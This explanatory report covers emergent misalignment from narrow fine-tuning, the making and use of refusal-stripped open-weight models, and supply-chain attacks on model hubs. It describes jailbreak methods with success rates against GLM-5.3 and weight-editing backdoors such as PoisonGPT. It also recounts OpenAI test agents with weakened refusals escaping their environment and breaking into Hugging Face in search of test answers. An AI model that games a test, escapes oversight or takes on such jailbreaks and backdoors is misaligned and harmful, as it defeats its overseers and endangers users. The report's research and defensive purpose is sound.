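Jan Betley and colleagues first showed in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. According to the Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions other answers that told users to electrocute themselves or recommended violence to make quick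 money. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including a Qwen model for programming.

Betley and colleagues' most informative control used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it. The apparent intent behind the code made the difference, since giving insecure code to someone who wants it for teaching is helpful, while slipping it to someone who doesn't want it is malicious. Nadaf also notes that the 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the fairer estimate.

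In later experiments, training on bad advice had strong effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The accounting firm might cause this by accident if its tax examples contained enough bad advice.

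The insecure-code result has proved harder to reproduce in open-weight models. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on Betley and colleagues' data. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the security-course version, the reverse of the original finding. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. The insecure-code versions averaged 0.00 across models on the usual eight questions.

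A score of zero on eight questions does not prove that nothing changed. Domingues and colleagues also built a much larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If *r* is the rate of a misbehavior before training and *r*′ the rate after, they report

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

which is the share of the possible worsening that actually happened. A rise from 50% to 70% gives Δ = 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. By this measure, insecure code did increase discrimination, by 0.18. Models that they trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning as such was to blame.

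Results varied widely between models. Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest, which is encouraging, but Gemma 4 still had a Δ of 0.425 for deception. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8 had such a low Δ because its unusual architecture prevented the adapter from reaching much of the model. If so, a different kind of training might still affect it. They trained each combination only once. Ministral also lost nearly seven points of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to reduced ability.

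### Why would a narrow lesson spread?

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a set of characters, and that bad training examples are evidence about which character is speaking. Nadaf looked for such a structure in the original Qwen2.5-14B by comparing its internal activity on identical text, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The activity differed along a few directions that were largely the same for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked those directions during harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These experiments intervened directly and had proper controls, but they tested only one model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful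 behavior it was being trained on, which may be the only reason the broad misalignment disappeared.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models trained on harmful data tended to answer more maliciously the closer a prompt was to that data. They measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the training data in the original model's internal representation, before any harmful training. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Rewriting advice in the training data as code, with the same content, cut misalignment by about half. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character, which should show more evenly across subjects.

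The two explanations differ less than they seem to. Li and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice changed models in similar internal directions (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical), but training on insecure code changed a model in an unrelated direction (−0.04). The ready-made misaligned models in Nadaf's study had all been trained on bad advice, so Li and colleagues would also expect them to share a direction. Distance could also explain why insecure code had so little effect on conversational questions in the open-weight models, though not why it had so much in GPT-4o. To help decide between the explanations, researchers could take a model in which insecure code causes broad misalignment and block Nadaf's directions while training it on such code.

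### Is a stripped model only an "answering machine"?

Losing refusals and becoming misaligned are separate changes, and researchers have seen each without the other. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the two Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after training, even though their misbehavior increased by about 0.22. Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-learning models complied with nearly every harmful request but kept their judgment of what is harmful. When asked, they still judged that the same requests broke the rules and that a safe assistant should refuse them. An instruction to think about safety first lowered the stripped Qwen model's harmfulness score from 5.00 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

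Researchers had altered all of these models for their own experiments. There is much less evidence about the stripped models that people download. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two of them, based on Gemma 4 and Qwen3 and released by the same prolific publisher, with the originals. Each model had to predict, week by week, whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall. None of the models refused this task, so any difference between a stripped model and its original had to be a side effect.

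Over 21,600 predictions, Gemma with its safeguards removed predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and Qwen did so 7.4 points more often. Both modified models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and clearly rose in Qwen. The modified models followed the required format as reliably as the originals, and no model predicted the market with any skill. Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance but drew up the list of doubt words afterward, so the evidence for increased optimism is stronger than the evidence for reduced doubt. The experiment did not test a random edit of the same size for comparison, so the optimism could come from removing refusals or from any disturbance of the weights.

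The accounting firm might care about such a shift if it used the model for forecasts, but optimism about stocks is hardly a hostile aim. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports more troubling behavior in existing models that comply with everything. A version of Qwen3-32B was often "egregiously misaligned" on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. It suggested dangerous and criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. A Qwen3.5 model modified by refusal ablation and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 without refusals were also misaligned to some degree. Missing refusals cannot explain the wish for world domination, because the questions did not ask for anything the original model would refuse.

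Not every stripped model is like this. *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model* reports anecdotally that a publicly available stripped Gemma 4 seemed to keep much the same personality as the original. The "answering machine" description is therefore about right for the abilities of a carefully ablated model, apart from a small loss of truthfulness, but it is unreliable as a description of character. The novelist who downloads a stripped model can expect it to write competently, but she can't infer from the missing refusals how it will otherwise behave. Running Domingues and colleagues' test on the most popular stripped models and their originals would show how often the rest of the character changes.

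## How many stripped models are in circulation, and who makes and uses them?

Thousands of stripped models are free to download, and people publish hundreds of new ones every month. An exact count is difficult because uploaders don't have to tell a model hub that they removed a model's refusals, and many copies of the same stripped model may exist under different names. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), gives the most detailed count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It measures how many models are available, and there is much less evidence about what harm people do with them.

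### The 10a Labs count

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that tend to mark stripped models, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 known prolific accounts. It found 17,727 repositories, which are folders of files that usually hold one model each. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the repositories into five groups.

| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
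| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

A compressed copy is a quantized version of a model that someone had already stripped.

Through October 2025, producers published about 89 originals a month. In November, a free tool that automates the removal of refusals came into use. Removing them had previously required some knowledge of how language models work internally. Over the next four and a half months, producers published about 338 originals a month, and the number of accounts making stripped models grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. At those rates, those months account for more than two-fifths of the originals published over a period of more than two years.

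The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, still well above 89. Some of those may have been made with the tool but not labeled, since 10a Labs found no indication of which method was used for 21% of all originals. People also had more open-weight models to strip.

About 61% of producers published only one stripped model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Producers mostly modify popular models. Chinese models made up 1% of new stripped models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since. Most are Alibaba's Qwen models, and 10a Labs attributes the increase to Qwen's wide use rather than a preference for Chinese models.

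About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. Going by Dombrowski and colleagues' measurements, a stripped model of that size is less dangerous than one with hundreds of billions of weights. The release of a thousand more small models may therefore matter less than the release of one very capable model.

### What happens after someone deletes the original

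Suppose a hobbyist strips a model with eight billion weights and publishes it on Hugging Face. A second account quantizes it for ordinary laptops, a third converts it for Apple computers, and a fourth adds it to a separate registry that lets people install models in one step. If Hugging Face deletes the hobbyist's repository, the other three versions still work because each contains a complete set of weights, and quantizing a model does not restore its refusals.

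Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but the copies are very unevenly spread. Other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, while other producers' models average fewer than two. 10a Labs concludes that removing a producer's originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability". This is convincing for popular models but less so for obscure ones, many of which presumably have no copies.

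Copying is concentrated among far fewer people than stripping is. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them alone made 36%. That account uses a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. About 80% of its output is stripped models. The third-largest account converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its output is stripped.

A hub would therefore reduce the supply of stripped models more by acting against a few copying accounts than by pursuing more than a thousand producers. The second-largest copying account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of the models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Even a thorough removal would leave the files on the computers of people who had already downloaded them, and anyone with the original open-weight model could strip it again.

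### Why the counts disagree

Two counts of stripped models reached quite different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, while *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 models.

| Study | Total | What the total includes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Originals only | Keywords and known accounts, sorted by GPT-5 |
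| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | The same |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories of text-generating models, copies included | Keywords and filtering rules |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | Links to known examples |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from whether they include copies. The choice of keywords also affects the totals. Sokhansanj's list included "roleplay", which also matches models for games and fiction whose makers may not have removed the models' refusals.

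Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models with unsafe requests. On average they complied with 80.0% of the requests, while unmodified models complied with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier draft.) Some stripped models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as versions with 70 billion. Counterterrorism researchers got a similar result in 2026, when they asked 27 models for help with terrorism. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Only 57% of responses across all 27 models were full refusals, so the other models were not very safe either.

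Lin and colleagues used models' origins as well as their labels to identify uncensored models. They started with 1,218 models that they knew to be uncensored and traced which others were derived from them or trained on datasets with harmful content. An uncensored model fine-tuned on harmful examples is probably still uncensored, even if its page on the hub doesn't mention it. A program trained to follow such links went through 17,104 models and marked 11,598 as uncensored.

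Lin and colleagues then tested a random 84 of the 11,598 models the program had marked as uncensored, and all 84 were. If a share *e* of the 11,598 were wrongly marked, the chance of drawing 84 correct ones would be (1 − *e*)⁸⁴. That chance falls below 5% once *e* exceeds about 3.5%, so the program probably marked few models wrongly.

"Uncensored" is a wider category than "stripped" because it includes base models, which have been through only the first stage of training and never learned to refuse anything. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral that never had any safeguards to remove. Their total therefore can't serve as a count of stripped models, even if every model was marked correctly.

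The 10a Labs total has a different weakness. Let *n* be the number of models a search finds, *p* the share of those finds that are correct, and *r* the share of all real cases that the search catches. The true number is then

*N* = *np* / *r*

10a Labs didn't measure what share of its 3,471 finds were correct or what share of the real cases its search caught, and no person checked GPT-5's sorting. The true number could therefore be higher or lower. To use invented rates, if 90% of the finds were correct and the search caught 60% of the real cases, the true number would be about 5,200. If 80% were correct and the search caught 90%, it would be about 3,100. The search also covered only Hugging Face. The figures probably make production look somewhat more concentrated than it is, because 10a Labs collected everything from 15 prolific accounts but needed a keyword match to find anyone else's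 work.

All three studies depend on what uploaders disclose. People who strip a model for users who want it stripped have good reason to advertise the change, but someone who alters a model to deceive its users is unlikely to put "uncensored" in the name. The totals therefore count models intended for users who know about the change, and are almost no help in estimating how many secretly altered models are on the hubs.

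Download figures don't measure the number of users either. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, not per person, and that someone who runs a model on a new rented computer each day may download it each time. The figures do show that the 20 most popular providers account for nearly 86% of downloads.

### What people do with stripped models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%.

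Programmers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated stripping tool appeared and coincided with the growth of the registry for one-step installation, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. 10a Labs infers that ease of installation drives use more than the supply of models does. That is plausible, but people were building more AI applications of every kind in those years, and 10a Labs does not compare these applications with ones that use ordinary models.

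GPT-5 also had a part in the study's most quotable finding, that 411 of the applications, or 25%, are explicitly malicious.

The category covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of adult fiction. 10a Labs calls the remaining 75% ambiguous and has no category for harmless applications. A hacking program may belong to a criminal or to a consultant whom companies hire to test their defenses, and its GitHub page often doesn't make clear which. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators.

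An application's existence also doesn't show that anyone uses it. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each (GitHub's form of bookmark), or about 11,600 in total.

Lin and colleagues looked more directly at criminal use. On three underground forums they found 32 listings that involved uncensored models, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots sold by others. The team also identified 52 web applications that run on uncensored models. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Some of the role-play content made with uncensored models sexualizes children, which is the clearest evidence of harmful use in any of the three studies. Some of the applications may use base models, however, so they may not all involve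 stripped models.

Stripped models are also sold openly. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which offers 144 AI models, including mainstream ones, commissioned an established producer to strip a Mistral model. Venice.ai reports that the stripped model refuses 2.2% of the time. For its own uncensored model, Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million tokens of input (several long novels). Other accounts have made 73 copies of the commissioned model. Among the 77 GitHub projects that use that model or Venice.ai's service, 10a Labs found at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Such sales may still be unusual. In October 2025, Sokhansanj examined 529 models on a large marketplace for hosted AI and found only one uncensored model.

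Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A novelist may need help writing a convincing murderer, and a security tester may have to write attack code to show a client that a flaw is real. Researchers need stripped models to study what safety training does, and most experiments on refusal ablation would be impossible without them.

Hosted models refuse some legitimate work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program for weaknesses. Hugging Face also met refusals after an intrusion in July 2026 and turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Nobody had stripped GLM-5.2, so the episode supports using open weights more than it supports removing safeguards. But a defender whose open-weight model also refused would have a good reason to strip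 it.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made the question of harm more urgent because it was much better at hacking than the small models that make up most of the counts. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. After a short delay for safety work, Z.ai published the weights on August 25, 2026, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

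*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), citing Anthropic's findings, reports that several developers released stripped copies within days. A commercial market for stripped models already existed. Venice.ai offered a stripped version of an earlier GLM model, made with the same automated tool that had increased production on Hugging Face.

On September 17 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3, calling it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. By Blanco's account, CAISI placed it about four months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI had found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

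Anthropic's tests followed on September 29, when Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. In another test, with less than an hour of a human expert's attention over a day, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

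Blanco also breaks down the 64% to 100% success rate against GLM-5.3's safeguards by method. Falsely claiming to be taking part in a security exercise worked 64% of the time, supplying the beginning of the model's reasoning worked 92% of the time, and refusal ablation worked every time. Only ablation changes the weights. Because the other two methods already worked in most attempts, stripping GLM-5.3 mainly made its help to attackers more reliable.

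On its first try, Anthropic's team spent about $4,400 on computing for the ablation, which cut refusals on one standard test from over 90% to about 3% with almost no loss of ability. The cost is far more than the few cents it once took to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only one person has to pay it, and everyone else can download the modified model. Blanco, citing the news site The Decoder, cautions that the safeguard tests did not run any code, so they measured how willing the model was to help and not whether the attacks would have worked.

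Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells access to hosted models, and stands to gain if customers or governments come to distrust open weights. Its finding that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models is also good publicity. But other testers support its view of GLM-5.3's capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks it first among open-weight models. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier may also be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4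 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that defenders benefit too. On October 6 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that the weights had been public for over a month and there was "little public evidence that much has changed". People who feared open-weight models had in effect predicted unprecedented damage, and Lambert expected them to be wrong. Blanco also knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert added that most documented AI-assisted attacks involved closed models.

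Lambert's observation is evidence against the prediction of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against smaller or slower harm. Six weeks is a short time, and victims of an attack seldom learn which model the attacker used or whether it had been stripped. Closed models are also overrepresented in the record of known attacks, because a company that hosts a model can see its customers' requests and report the criminal ones, while nobody monitors a stripped model running on the attacker's own machine.

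Later that month, critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed in a rush that some called "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but admitted to being nervous and now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive and hurried repairs. But a working exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the browser flaws that Epoch AI found with GLM-5.3, an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Disclosures also show that people are finding flaws, often to fix them. The month's most dramatic crime, a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is also poor evidence of harm from AI. Lambert notes that thieves were robbing that industry long before AI could help them.

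## What has happened on model hubs?

Most stripped models are labeled as stripped. Publicly known cases of someone deceiving a hub's users are much rarer. The deceiver may change a model's behavior, hide code in the files that come with it, or publish it under a false name, and several of the known cases combine two of these. The accounting firm would get bad answers from a model with altered behavior, and hidden code would attack its computers. A false name would make the firm more likely to download either kind of model.

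### PoisonGPT

The best-known case of altered behavior is a demonstration from 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The edited model answered other questions much as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the *h*. Their company, Mithril Security, was developing a tool to prove where models come from, and they wanted to show why people might need one.

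Huynh and Hardouin imagined a school that downloads the model for history lessons, tries a few questions and gets sensible answers. They also tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, which measures how models handle hateful language, and the scores differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. The ToxiGen result is weak support for that conclusion, because a test about hateful language would not reveal a false answer about the moon landing. A history quiz might have revealed it, but only if it happened to include that question, and someone checking a downloaded model doesn't know which fact to ask about.

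The model probably deceived nobody. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports just over 40 downloads, and Huynh told the magazine that the people who downloaded it almost certainly knew about the edit and wanted to study it. The model's page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but didn't mention the planted falsehood.

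Mithril did not tell Hugging Face about the upload beforehand. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced the edit, so the episode doesn't show whether the hub or its users would have found it on their own. A Hugging Face spokeswoman told Vice that the hub's procedures would limit the reach of such an attack, and that Mithril's framing advertised its product. But she agreed that the available methods for examining a model can miss critical aspects of its behavior.

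Mithril needed the misspelling because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under its real name. Criminals had already used lookalike names to spread malware through registries for ordinary software, and Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes the same practice on Hugging Face.

### Malicious model files

Some file formats for saving models can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone opens the file. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained such harmful code. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* uses "backdoor" in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, and the code did not change how the models answered questions.

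JFrog said its count excluded false alarms, but it also said that most of the "malicious" code on the hub seemed to come from researchers and bug hunters showing what was possible, for example by opening the user's calculator program. The figure of 100 is therefore better read as a count of files that could run unwanted code than of attacks.

One file went further and gave remote control of the user's computer to whoever controlled an internet address belonging to a South Korean research network. A second account uploaded a nearly identical file, with a title resembling the first account's name and a warning not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers had made both files, and criticized them for publishing code that worked. To find out what they wanted, JFrog let the code connect from a decoy computer stocked with fake passwords. The connection lasted a day, but nobody sent a command.

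Another model from the second account may have harmed real users. Some reported dangerous code in it, which JFrog took to mean that they had been harmed. Hugging Face blocked the model after several reports. Its scanner was already marking suspicious files as unsafe, but people could still download them. Hugging Face had also developed a safer file format for weights, and in 2025 JFrog began scanning the hub's models in partnership with the company. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites another JFrog count, in which 400 of more than a million models contained malicious code (under 0.04%).

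In January 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two models whose malicious code Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. This code also gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and improved the scanner. Neither model imitated a well-known one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like trials of a new method, so there is little reason to think they fooled many people. Many legitimate models use the same risky file format, and Hugging Face has chosen to scan such files rather than ban them.

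### Abandoned account names

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's account name and the model's title. After a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed how a stranger could exploit this.

Suppose the accounting firm's software fetches a tax model from a small developer. A larger company buys the developer, moves the model to its own account and deletes the developer's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the software keeps working and nobody at the firm notices the change. A stranger then registers the deleted account's name and uploads a different model under the old title. The stranger's model takes priority over the redirect, so the firm's software fetches it without an error message. If the developer had deleted its account without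 moving the model, the software would have stopped working for a while, and somebody at the firm might have investigated.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both services still listed models whose publishers had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that gave them access to the machines running it on both services. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names a stranger could claim.

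Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now searches daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. But in September 2025, the pair wrote that the risk "still exists" for anyone who fetches models by name alone. They advise developers to request one exact version of a model or keep their own checked copy.

The researchers claimed the names themselves and did not report finding a criminal who had done the same. Their uploads contained code, but the same method would work for altered weights. It would also deceive customers careful enough to notice the misspelling in "EleuterAI", because the name is spelled correctly and once belonged to the right publisher.

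### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Within weeks, someone published an imitation under another account name. The security company HiddenLayer found the imitation on May 7, when it was the top trending repository on Hugging Face.

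HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitator had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a particular file after downloading. On Windows, that file fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the file to treat the computer as fully compromised and wipe it. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without any visible sign.

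The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the figure "almost certainly artificially inflated", and the evidence is good. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The inflated numbers probably helped deceive people, because they pushed the fake to the top of the list and made it look popular. The number of people who ran the file is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

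HiddenLayer also found six older repositories under a second account with nearly the same malicious code. Most used the names of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and one offered an "uncensored" version of Gemma. People who downloaded that version wanted a model with its restrictions removed and may have known that someone had altered it, but they did not expect password-stealing malware.

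### The July 2026 intrusion

All of these cases involved files uploaded in the ordinary way, but in July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face's own systems. That is potentially worse for users, because someone with enough control over a hub could replace a model under its publisher's real name, leaving no misspelling for users to notice.

Earlier, in April 2024, The Hacker News reported that researchers at the security company Wiz had found ways for a malicious model to give an attacker access to other customers' models. Two months later, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder might have obtained secret credentials from Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. It canceled some of the credentials but did not say how many users the breach affected.

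The July intrusion lasted from July 9 to 13. Hugging Face noticed it through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

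To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, and it wanted AI to do most of the reading. It first tried hosted models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work. The records were full of real attack commands, and Hugging Face said the providers' safeguards could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the records inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

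At that stage Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an "unrestricted open-weight one". Both guesses were wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work so that the test would measure what they could do. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release, and reports that the agents had found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access.

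The developer had weakened its own models' refusals for a legitimate purpose and then lost control of the models. This was not an unauthorized modification, though it was reasonable to suspect a stripped open-weight model. The incident is still relevant to stripped models because it shows what highly capable models with reduced refusals can do. However, the models' persistence in cheating on the test evidently mattered as much as the missing refusals.

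Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. According to the timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls such assurances "bounded findings". Finding no unauthorized change in the records reviewed doesn't show that nobody had the power to make one. Caution is justified here because the agents held credentials with write access and the reconstruction covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Tampering with public models still seems unlikely, since the agents were looking for test answers and changing a stranger's model would not have helped them find any.

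Hugging Face closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it.

### Has a secretly altered model deceived real users?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which someone secretly changed a model's values and real users relied on the altered model, believing it was the original. The security company AISLE writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that hidden changes in a model's behavior are a threat that "has already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration with about 40 downloads. The incidents with real or probable victims, such as the fake 23andMe model, involved malware or stolen credentials.

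The lack of confirmed cases could mean that such attacks are rare, or that people seldom notice them. Suppose there have been *n* attacks, and each has a probability *d* of being discovered and made public, independently of the others. The chance that none has come to light is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If half of all such attacks came to light (*d* = 0.5), the chance that ten attacks would all go undiscovered would be about 0.1%. If one in a hundred came to light (*d* = 0.01), the chance that 50 attacks would all go undiscovered would be about 60%. These rates are invented, but they show that an empty record is good evidence that attacks are rare only if *d* is fairly high.

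There are good reasons to think *d* is low. Malicious code is comparatively easy to find because scanners can recognize it, and several companies search the hubs for it every day. Trend Micro points out that tools for analyzing code are poorly suited to finding a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that a model with a backdoor behaves normally under almost all conditions. Victims of an altered model are also less likely to complain. Someone whose cryptocurrency disappears knows that something has happened, but an accounting firm whose model gives slightly slanted advice would probably blame the ordinary errors of language models. The one well-known altered model, PoisonGPT, came to light because its makers announced it.

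But *n* may well be low too. A criminal who steals passwords can sell them the same day, and the method works no matter which model the victim meant to download. Changing a model's values takes more skill and earns nothing until somebody uses the model for something important and it gives the answer the criminal wanted. Even for malware, which pays better, JFrog found it in no more than 0.04% of models, and attributed much of what it had found earlier to researchers.

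Mithril, JFrog, HiddenLayer and AISLE all had security products to promote, so they had a strong incentive to publicize any confirmed case of a secretly altered model harming a customer. AISLE was still citing a three-year-old demonstration in 2026, which suggests that nobody had found a better example. This evidence would be stronger if the companies searched for altered values as thoroughly as they search for malicious code.

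Large-scale attacks of this kind on ordinary users are probably rare so far. If a model misled many thousands of people in the same way, many of them would have a chance to notice, and criminals have easier ways to make money. Targeted attacks are much harder to rule out. A government or a business rival might alter one model for one victim, with a trigger that nobody else would type, and the attack could easily go undiscovered for years. Researchers could learn more by randomly sampling the copies that strangers have re-uploaded to hubs, comparing each with its original, and investigating any undisclosed differences.

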